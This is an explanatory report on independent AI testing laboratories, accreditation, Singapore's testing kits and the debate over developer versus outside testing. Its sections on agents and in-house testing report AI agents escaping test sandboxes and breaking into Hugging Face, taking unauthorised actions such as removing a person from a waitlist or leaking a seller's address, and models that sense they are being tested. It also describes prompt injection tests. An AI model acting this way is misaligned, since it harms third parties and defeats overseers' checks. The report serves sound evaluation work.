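# Independent AI testing laboratories: how governments help private firms set them up, and what third-party testing adds

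## What an AI testing laboratory is and what accreditation means

An AI testing laboratory is an organisation that examines AI systems it did not build and reports what it finds. The system may be a chatbot that answers a bank's customers, a program that ranks job applicants, or one of the large general-purpose models that such products run on. A laboratory can consist of a few engineers, rented computing power and a contract that gives them access to the client's system. It is also called an "assurance lab", after AI assurance. AI assurance means measuring an AI system, or how a company manages it, and giving other people evidence they can rely on.

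AI testing laboratories are new, but they take their vocabulary from an older field called conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, a process or an organisation meets stated requirements. Specialised institutions were inspecting steam boilers across Europe in the late nineteenth century, and their successors now test products ranging from toys to radio transmitters. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standards that define the field's terms. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains these terms.

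### Who does the testing

First-party testing, which AI developers usually call in-house testing, is done by the company that makes the system. Second-party testing is done by an organisation with a user's interest in the system, usually a prospective buyer. Third-party testing is done by an organisation that neither makes nor buys the system. For example, if a hospital wants software that summarises doctors' notes, the software company tests it before the sale, the hospital tests it on some old records, and an outside laboratory may then test it for either of them.

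These labels describe roles, and one organisation can hold several. The company that built the note-taking software on another firm's model is a buyer when it tests the model and a maker when it tests its own product. A government institute is a third party when it examines a model on the public's behalf, but a second party if its ministry is about to buy that model. The definition of a third party doesn't specify who pays for the testing, and in many older schemes the maker does.

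Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration, in which the maker vouches for its own product, generally suits cases where a faulty product would do little harm, where the law punishes those who sell one, or where it can be removed from the market. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives high risk as one reason to use an outside laboratory. Much of the argument about AI testing is about which of these descriptions fits AI.

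### Testing, auditing, certifying, accrediting

Testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might test a chatbot by asking it 5,000 questions and reporting that 12 of the answers revealed personal data. Deciding whether 12 is too many is a separate step, which can be left to someone else.

An audit uses records and other facts to establish how far an organisation meets its requirements. The auditor of an AI company might read its incident log, ask who approves releases and check that the approvals happened, without running the model. Writers on AI often use "audit" for tests of a system too, so it is worth checking what an "AI audit" covered.

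Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. It can be based on several tests and audits, and many schemes add surveillance, in which the certifier keeps checking samples from the factory or the shops. Surveillance is harder to leave out for software than for a product like a kettle, because the developer of a chatbot may change it every month after it is tested.

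Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent to do a stated kind of task. It is not an assessment of any product, so a company that advertises its chatbot as "tested by an accredited laboratory" has not told buyers whether the chatbot passed.

### The chain of trust

Testing starts with a standard, a document that sets requirements and often the method for checking them. For a water pipe, a performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and includes a test, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge, even if a maker has a better material. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards for that reason. They also warn that standards can leave something out. If a standard for coffee pots covers the cord but not the heating element, even careful testing against it can't show that the pot is electrically safe. Likewise,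 a chatbot test that covers insults but not medical advice can't show that the chatbot is safe.

The next level is the accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain or a programme that NIST runs in the United States. These bodies follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. According to Carnahan and Phelps, an accreditation body declares its own compliance with that standard and is then evaluated by its peers from other countries. Bodies that pass accept results from laboratories the others have accredited. Two international associations ran these arrangements until Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) took over from both on 1 January 2026. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives its principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

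The accreditation body assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The standard applies regardless of how many staff a laboratory has, so an AI testing firm of five people can seek accreditation. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers those that audit how companies manage AI.

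A laboratory applies for accreditation for specific tests. Assessors who know the subject then carry out an on-site assessment, checking the written procedures, equipment, staff training and records of past work. The laboratory has to correct any problems they find. The assessment can establish that a laboratory works in an orderly way, but its results can still be wrong. Proficiency testing is meant to catch such errors. An organiser gives several laboratories the same item, such as a water sample with a known amount of lead, and compares their results. A laboratory whose result is far from the others has to explain the difference.

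A laboratory that passes its assessment receives accreditation with a scope, which lists the tests the assessors found it competent to perform. The accreditation covers only those tests. A laboratory accredited to test face-recognition software may also test chatbots, and may do it well, but the assessors have not checked its competence to do so.

Accreditation also does not prove that a laboratory is independent of the developer whose system it tests. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to all organisations that do laboratory work, and Carnahan and Phelps include manufacturers' in-house laboratories. The standard requires impartiality, which it defines as having no conflicts of interest or resolving them so that they do not distort the work. An AI developer's own testing team could in principle meet that requirement.

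The chain ends with the test report and its readers. The maker can cite the report in its own declaration, a certifier can base a certificate on it, or a buyer or regulator can use it directly. These readers have not repeated the test or visited the laboratory. They rely on the report because they trust the accreditation body, but they should still check whether the test was within the laboratory's scope and whether the standard covers what they are worried about.

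### An older example: the Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, requires employers to use independently approved equipment in many cases. The requirement covers electrical products and 36 other types of product, according to OSHA's *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026). OSHA recognises private laboratories as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs) and accepts their certifications rather than testing the equipment itself.

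The scheme grew out of a dispute over competition. OSHA's rules had once named, or implied, only two acceptable certifiers, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. According to OSHA, other testing organisations protested that this was costing them money, and a 1988 rule opened the work to any organisation that qualified. *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, in the online federal code (eCFR), lists the conditions. A laboratory must have the equipment, trained staff and written procedures for every item it approves. It must inspect production at the factory and check in the field that nobody misuses its mark. It must be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests and of the employers who use that equipment, and it must have fair procedures for reporting results and handling complaints.

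An applicant lists the test standards it wants to work under. OSHA staff review the application and generally visit the site. The agency publishes a preliminary finding, gives the public at least 30 days to object, and then decides. Its letter of recognition states the scope and is valid for five years. The laboratory pays the full cost of this process in advance, as well as the cost of later audits. OSHA can revoke the recognition, but only after giving the laboratory a chance to correct the fault. If the laboratory asks for a hearing, OSHA has the burden of proof.

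Here the regulator, OSHA, does the job that an accreditation body normally does. It is not quite clear how closely OSHA follows the international standards. Carnahan and Phelps wrote in 2018 that it requires laboratories to comply with both ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065. The regulation mentions neither, and OSHA writes in its undated *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is still considering closer alignment with the two.

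A laboratory's scope has to be updated when test standards are withdrawn. In February 2026 OSHA removed 16 test standards from its list because the organisations that wrote them had withdrawn them. Most covered electrical equipment for places with explosive gas or dust. One laboratory, Intertek, lost 15 entries from its scope as a result. In the same notice, OSHA explained that it does not list test methods, because a method is a technical procedure for carrying out a test, whereas a test standard must set safety requirements for a type of product. Many of the question sets that AI researchers use to score models are methods in this sense, because they produce a number without setting a threshold for safety.

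The legal duty in this scheme falls on the employer. OSHA has no authority to make manufacturers certify anything, but manufacturers' customers may buy only approved equipment, so manufacturers ask a laboratory for a quotation and pay for the test. If the product passes, the laboratory lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on it. OSHA inspectors look for that mark in workplaces and can penalise employers whose equipment lacks it. OSHA warns that employers who mistake an invalid mark for a genuine one are still in violation. The laboratories have no public powers, since recognition "is not a delegation or grant of government authority" (OSHA, 2025).

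OSHA's scheme is built around private laboratories, but it allows exceptions. If no recognised laboratory handles a type of electrical equipment, another federal agency or a state or local authority can approve it. For custom-made equipment, OSHA accepts the manufacturer's own test data, provided the employer keeps the data for inspection.

### Models and applications

It is harder to identify what a laboratory tested with AI than with an electric drill, because most AI products have at least two layers. The model is the trained program, and the application is what somebody builds on it by adding instructions, documents, filters and connections to other software. The deployer is the organisation that puts the application to use, and it has often built the application on another company's model.

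Model tests check what a model can do across many possible uses, such as whether it will help someone write malicious code. Application tests check whether one product does its job in its own setting. For a bank's chatbot, that includes quoting the right interest rate and keeping each customer's details hidden from other customers. Neither kind of test can replace the other. A model that does well in testing can still leak secrets if the deployer connects it to the wrong database, and an application's filters can hide a dangerous ability that remains available to anyone with direct access to the model.

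Under an OSHA rule for a similar problem, laboratories judge an electrical component only as part of the finished product, but they must also establish that the component meets its own standard, either by testing it themselves or by accepting another qualified organisation's work. Someone who tests an AI application could treat the model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the components in OSHA's rule come with stated limits on their use, while developers sell general-purpose models for almost anything.

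### Public testers, and four views of who should test

Several governments have also set up their own testing bodies, which are best known for their work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

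The American counterpart, part of NIST, dates from the same month. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) reported the government's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shortly after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and testing for abilities that may endanger national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

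Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. It opened in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre and took its present name in May 2024.

There are four main views of who should do the testing. Some would leave it to the developers, who know their systems best and have access to them first. Others favour a market of private laboratories that sell tests to developers and deployers, and Singapore's government is helping to build such a market, including a system of accreditation. Advocates of licensing also want private testers, but they want the law to determine which ones may do the work. American proposals call such a tester an independent verification organisation, and the European Union already has notified bodies, which its member states designate to carry out the assessments that EU law requires. A fourth group would give the job to public bodies like the AI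 Security Institute and CAISSI, which do not depend on developers for contracts.

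## What the laboratories test and how a test is carried out

AI testing laboratories do four main kinds of work. They test applications built on language models, such as a bank's chatbot. They test agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little human supervision. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. They also examine how an organisation designed, checked and released its system.

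### Testing applications

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Developers usually test their models before release, but the applications built on them need their own tests, partly because the tolerable error rate depends on the use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) points out that this rate is lower in a clinic than at a customer service desk.

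The foundation belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. In January 2026, IMDA published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide that describes two main testing methods, benchmarks and red teaming.

A benchmark works like an exam, with a set of prompts, a measure such as the percentage of correct answers, and an evaluator that marks the answers. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a person or another language model. A rule works well for multiple-choice answers, but it will reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. A language model can mark thousands of free-text answers, but it may give longer answers higher marks or mark the same answer differently on different runs, so IMDA wants human experts to check a sample.

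In red teaming, people or programs probe the system and adapt their prompts to its replies. They can find problems that nobody thought to include in the benchmark or that appear only after several turns of conversation.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The prompts also have to fit the product. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may just run public question sets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considers these only a starting point. In an IMDA case study that supports his view, the British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai began with public collections, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another, then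 added 386 prompts written by people for this service, with tricks such as doctored content. According to IMDA, the tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

### The five risks in IMDA's kit

The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

To test for inaccuracy, a laboratory can break a long answer into separate claims and check each one. Precision is the share of the application's claims that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. For example, if the expected answer contains five claims and a chatbot makes four, three of them correct, its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. Where no expected answer exists, the laboratory checks whether the source documents support each claim. The laboratory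 also asks questions outside the application's subject, which a shop's chatbot should decline to answer.

There are two tests for bias. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups, such as the shares of men and women that a recruitment tool shortlists. Perturbation testing changes one detail, such as the name on a CV, and checks whether the recommendation changes. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias, because each use needs its own definition of fairness.

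When a laboratory tests an application for data leakage or for undesirable content such as hate speech, it records what the application produces, how often, and how much effort a user needs to get it. It also checks whether the application still answers harmless requests, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A hostile prompt can reach an application directly, when the user types an instruction meant to override the application's safety rules, or indirectly, when somebody hides the instruction in a web page or document that the application will read. To test for indirect attacks, the laboratory plants such a document, asks an innocent question that leads the application to it, and checks whether the application follows the hidden instruction. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

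Laboratories often produce attack prompts in bulk. The testing firm AIDX started with 68 questions about culture, race, religion and general safety from Fourtitude, a company that supplies chatbots in Southeast Asia. AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 hostile prompts and combined these with ten attack techniques. This method covers many variations with little effort. However, prompts that come from the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so 680 of them provide less information than 680 unrelated prompts would.

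All these tests examine the application's output. If the results are poor, the laboratory can test the parts separately, for instance by switching off a filter and running the prompts again. This can be worthwhile even when the results are good, because an application that searches a company's files may give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong document. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an outside test of a search assistant of this type at Singapore Airlines, which the airline carried out with IMDA and the testing firm Resaro. The testers combined several automatic measures with review by subject experts.

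### Deciding what counts as a pass

IMDA sets no universal pass mark. Each organisation chooses its own before testing, so that it can't adjust it to fit the results. For severe or illegal outputs, IMDA recommends a "hard-gate", which allows no failures on the benchmark. In other cases, the organisation can compare the application with a human doing the same job, an earlier version or the underlying model. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes subject still leads to an investigation.

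Someone has to read the failures after the test, because an application that is 99% accurate may be dangerous in the remaining 1%, and a low score can also be the result of an evaluator's mistake. IMDA advises breaking results down by topic or type of user, repeating tests to see how much the answers vary, and reporting confidence intervals. It also lets an organisation relax its threshold after the test if the organisation documents its evidence. That is sensible when a safeguard elsewhere makes a failure harmless, but readers of a "pass" should therefore ask what the threshold was before the test.

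The kit may have influence beyond Singapore. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the country has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds partly on the kit.

### A worked example: a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank hires a laboratory to find out how often its new chatbot gives customers wrong answers. The bank and the laboratory agree that an answer fails if it contradicts the bank's current documents or makes a claim they don't support. The bank will accept a failure rate of up to 3%. It also requires, as a hard gate, that no answer expose a customer to fraud.

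The laboratory draws 300 questions at random from those that customers asked during a trial, after removing names and account numbers. It records the date, the version of the model and the bank's instructions to it, then puts each question to the chatbot. A language model compares the answers with the bank's documents. Two people check every answer it marks as a failure and a random sample of the rest.

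The final count is 6 failures in 300, or 2%. Another 300 questions would probably have given a slightly different number, so the laboratory adds a 95% confidence interval. A method that produces such intervals will capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For small percentages, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of prompts (300), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%. The simpler textbook formula gives 0.4% to 3.6%, but it is unusable when there are no failures, because its interval then shrinks to exactly zero.

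The observed failure rate is below the bank's 3% mark, but the interval extends above it. The laboratory can therefore report that the chatbot scored better than the pass mark, but not that its true failure rate is below 3%. If the rate stayed at 2%, the laboratory would need about 1,200 questions to bring the upper end of the interval just under 3%. Asking the same 300 questions several times would show how consistent the chatbot is, but would not make up for having too few questions.

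Then the laboratory reads the six failures. In four, the chatbot quotes a savings rate from an old leaflet, and in one it invents a fee. In the sixth, it tells a customer with a stolen card to wait until the branch opens on Monday. That answer breaches the hard gate, so the chatbot fails the test despite its 2% failure rate.

The laboratory may report that this version of the chatbot, on that date, gave wrong or unsupported answers to 6 of 300 questions sampled from the trial, and that the rate for similar questions is probably between 0.9% and 4.3%. It must not call the chatbot "98% safe", because the test didn't cover bias, data leakage, hostile prompts or questions unlike those in the trial, such as those customers would ask during a banking crisis.

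The bank removes the old leaflet and rewrites the chatbot's instructions about stolen cards. The chatbot is now a different system, so the old result no longer describes it. Running the original 300 questions again will show whether the repairs worked and whether they broke anything else those questions cover. But the bank has seen those questions and made the repairs with them in mind, so a clean score is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles other questions. The laboratory needs a fresh sample of questions to estimate the new failure rate. It also needs one if the company that supplies the underlying model changes that model, even if the bank changes nothing.

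Even if the chatbot has no failures on the fresh sample of 300 questions, its true failure rate could still be 1%. A chatbot that fails on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure (0.99 to the power of 300). If customers ask 10,000 questions a day, a 1% rate means about 100 wrong answers a day. To detect rarer failures, the laboratory would need a far larger test. It would have to ask about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 questions.

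The interval describes questions drawn at random from those of ordinary customers, so it does not apply to an attacker who looks for prompts that make the system fail. Suppose a separate test finds that a certain attack works on 2% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from the replies and can share successful prompts. For this risk, the skill and time the testers needed are more useful to report than an average failure rate.

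### Testing agents

An agent can send messages, change records or spend money, so a mistake may do harm before anyone reads its final answer. In October 2026 IMDA released a second starter kit, for agents. It has four steps, which Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证* lists:

1. Identify the risks, such as erroneous or unauthorised actions.
2. Design tests that are close to real use but limit the harm they could do.
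3. Run the tests and analyse the logs of what the agent did.
4. Keep monitoring the agent and test it again.

The warning about harm in the second step stems from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software, to complete a task. A laboratory therefore needs a closed copy of the systems the agent will use, with invented customers and money, and has to check that the agent cannot get out of it.

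IMDA wants testers to examine everything an agent does, including its reasoning, and not only its final output. In CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, IMDA chief executive Ng Cher Pong says testers should look at which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it kept to its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

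*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes two incidents in which an AI agent could have passed a test that checked only whether it was getting the booking or sale done. A user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

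The same problem would arise if the bank let its chatbot cancel and replace stolen cards. In a test, the chatbot might cancel the right card and send the right message, but the log might show that it had broken the bank's privacy rules by opening three other customers' accounts to find the card. The log of actions is stronger evidence here than the chatbot's written reasoning, which may leave out what led to a choice.

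Agent tests are also slower than chatbot tests, since one run can involve dozens of actions. A laboratory that has time for only 30 runs and sees no unauthorised action can't rule out that the agent would take one in nearly 10% of runs.

### Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone do harm, so a high score can be a cause for concern. This is difficult to assess because much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both good and bad uses. A chemist trying to make a medicine and one trying to make a poison may ask about the same procedure.

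DualChem is a benchmark of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. The testing company Scale AI developed DualChem with the US government's CAISSI under a research agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover designing molecules, making them and managing information, among other subjects.

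Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgements of how serious each dual-use risk was differed significantly from those of experts. Models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often when the risk was low and the benefit high. Madhu Sehwag, who leads research at Scale, told FedScoop that they found no such relationship.

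The refusal result is more useful to a developer because it points to a fault the developer can try to correct. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Scale says it is interested in "uplift", the help a novice gets from a model beyond what they already know. A score on 600 questions measures the model's knowledge, but measuring uplift directly would require comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

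*CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a similar result in computer security and concludes that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. It contains 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each with three phases: analysing the weakness, showing that it is real, and writing an attack that uses it. The main score estimates how much a model's reply reduces the work that remains for an attacker. For a selected subset of tasks, the researchers can also run the model's code to see whether it works.

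Scale kept the DualChem questions private, or "held out", so that developers could not train models on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI, by contrast, used published sources for MedChemBench, a test it made for its own models. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* explains that the test's 99 problems in medicinal chemistry come from 117 papers and patents. The company's best model earned 84.5% of the available credit. But OpenAI can't rule out that its models were trained on those sources, as Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports, so some of the score may reflect memory instead of reasoning. Because the DualChem questions are private, however, outsiders can't check whether they are good ones.

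Dangerous-capability tests also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every model can answer no longer helps to tell them apart. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. It found that many tasks in biology benchmarks had reached this point, while recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. A laboratory that reports only an average across all tasks could therefore miss much of the change.

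### Assessing how a system was built

Tests can show that a bank's chatbot gives bad advice about stolen cards, but not why nobody at the bank noticed. Assessors can find that out by interviewing people and reading records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for such an assessment, which covers every stage from the decision to build a system to monitoring it in use.

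The assessor starts with a table of who should be responsible for what at each stage. An interview protocol then provides separate questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people whom the system affects, to establish whether those with responsibilities carried them out. The assessor compares the answers, data, models and test results with a maturity matrix, a scoring guide that describes good practice at each stage. The matrix covers both how people worked and the quality of what they produced. Finally, the assessor fills in a report template, borrowed in part from business accounting, which has room for recommended improvements.

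The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that labels business documents in a large private company and on another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report that the method was usable in both organisations and identified problems particular to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment within a project matters.

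This evidence is encouraging but early. The people who designed the method also carried out both trials, so it is unclear whether other assessors would reach the same conclusions. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to prove that a better process causes better results, and they call for larger and longer studies. A good process score would give the bank a reason to expect fewer mistakes in future, but it would not replace the 300 questions.

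### What customers can buy

In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells assessments, launched three AI services. The table is based on Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

| Service | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of high-risk biometric AI, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data, following the EU AI Act | For now, help in preparing for the assessment that the law requires |
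| Performance testing of language-model applications | The finished product's correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An independent evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management assessment of one AI product | How well the company identifies and controls the product's risks, based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | If successful, a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

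The biometric service is a pilot, because BSI is not yet a notified body under the EU's AI Act. Once it is, a positive assessment should lead to an official EU certificate. The EU has postponed the requirements for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

None of the three services tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The other two services match the application tests and process assessments described above, and a buyer could easily confuse them. If the bank bought the performance test, it would learn how often its chatbot was wrong, but Biometric Update mentions no certificate for that service. If it bought the risk management assessment, it could earn a certificate and a mark to show its customers, but these would cover how the bank manages the chatbot's risks, not the accuracy of its answers.

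## The case for leaving testing with the developers

The company that builds an AI model tests it first, and on one view it should also remain the main tester. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed this idea at a conference in September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he said that a company that isn't confident in its product's safety should follow the same rule as any other company: "don't release it".

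Few people who hold this view would exclude outsiders completely. Later that month, Huang himself signed an accord that calls for outside auditors. The usual position is that people should rely mainly on the developer's own tests, and that outsiders should take part by agreement with the company.

### What in-house testing consists of

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with stricter safeguards in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two of the company's tests. In one, Mythos found 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. In the other, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed test environment, and ran the model through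 more than 1,800 scenarios in it. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also had people attempt difficult scientific tasks with the model's help, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on the blog thezvi. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are estimates and do not directly measure how much the model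 helped.

Besides testing the finished model, the company monitors training, reviews internal transcripts and uses interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. Three outside organisations also tested the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The company itself makes the final decision on whether a model has reached them. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would not make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead gave the model to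 a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### Why insiders may be better placed

The main argument for in-house testing is that developers have more access to their models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. An outside laboratory that can only send prompts to such a model has little evidence beyond its responses. The developer can compare versions from different stages of training, read logs of how employees use the model, and look at its internal computations.

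Outside testers agree that this access matters, but they conclude that a company can share it with people it does not employ, as Anthropic has begun to do. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer does. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

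In-house testers can also act quickly on what they find. If a half-trained model tries to leave its sandbox in the morning, the team may be able to change the training and repeat the test the same day. Outsiders often arrive too late for that. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The fall in sandbox escapes from 39% to 3.1% is consistent with repeated testing and repair. However, the newest model also showed the most suspicion that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

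Outside testing could also expose developers' secrets. Anthropic says that some information about its models would help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, companies worry that evaluators could take such secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. However, the information a company guards most closely may also be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

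The argument that the expertise lies with developers was stronger a few years ago. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic replied that red-teaming talent "currently resides within private AI labs", according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). The software company Databricks told NTIA that AI auditing was too immature for the government to require third-party audits. NTIA agreed that there were too few evaluators, but saw this as a reason for the federal government to support independent testing.

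The field is still small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. But Anthropic now plans to have the consultancy Accenture red-team its models. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

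David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, has called outsiders' assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The science of evaluation is immature. Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. But that problem also affects the developers' own tests.

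Another argument is that good practice can spread without outside compulsion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. The evidence for this effect is his own account, and he accepts that competition also pushes companies away from good practice.

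### Conflicts of interest, deadlines and missing details

The obvious objection is that the company testing the model also profits from selling it. This matters even if nobody falsifies a result, because many results leave room for judgement. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic reports rising scores on biological risk without making clear what score would have crossed the next threshold. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the company can always decide that the new model is only slightly more capable than the last one.

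Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's decisions are good most of the time, and he agrees with its decision on biology. He rejects its decision on an autonomy threshold because METR, an outside organisation, had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close. Readers could challenge the decision on these grounds only because METR had published its estimate.

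Commercial pressure on release dates is easier to observe in how companies treat outside testers than in their internal work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine a model called Astra before its release. It got four, according to its disclosure, quoted by NPR. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. In-house teams can start earlier, but they work towards the same release date.

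Companies do sometimes accept a delay. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These cases show that in-house safety work can override a launch plan, but not how often it failed to do so when it should have.

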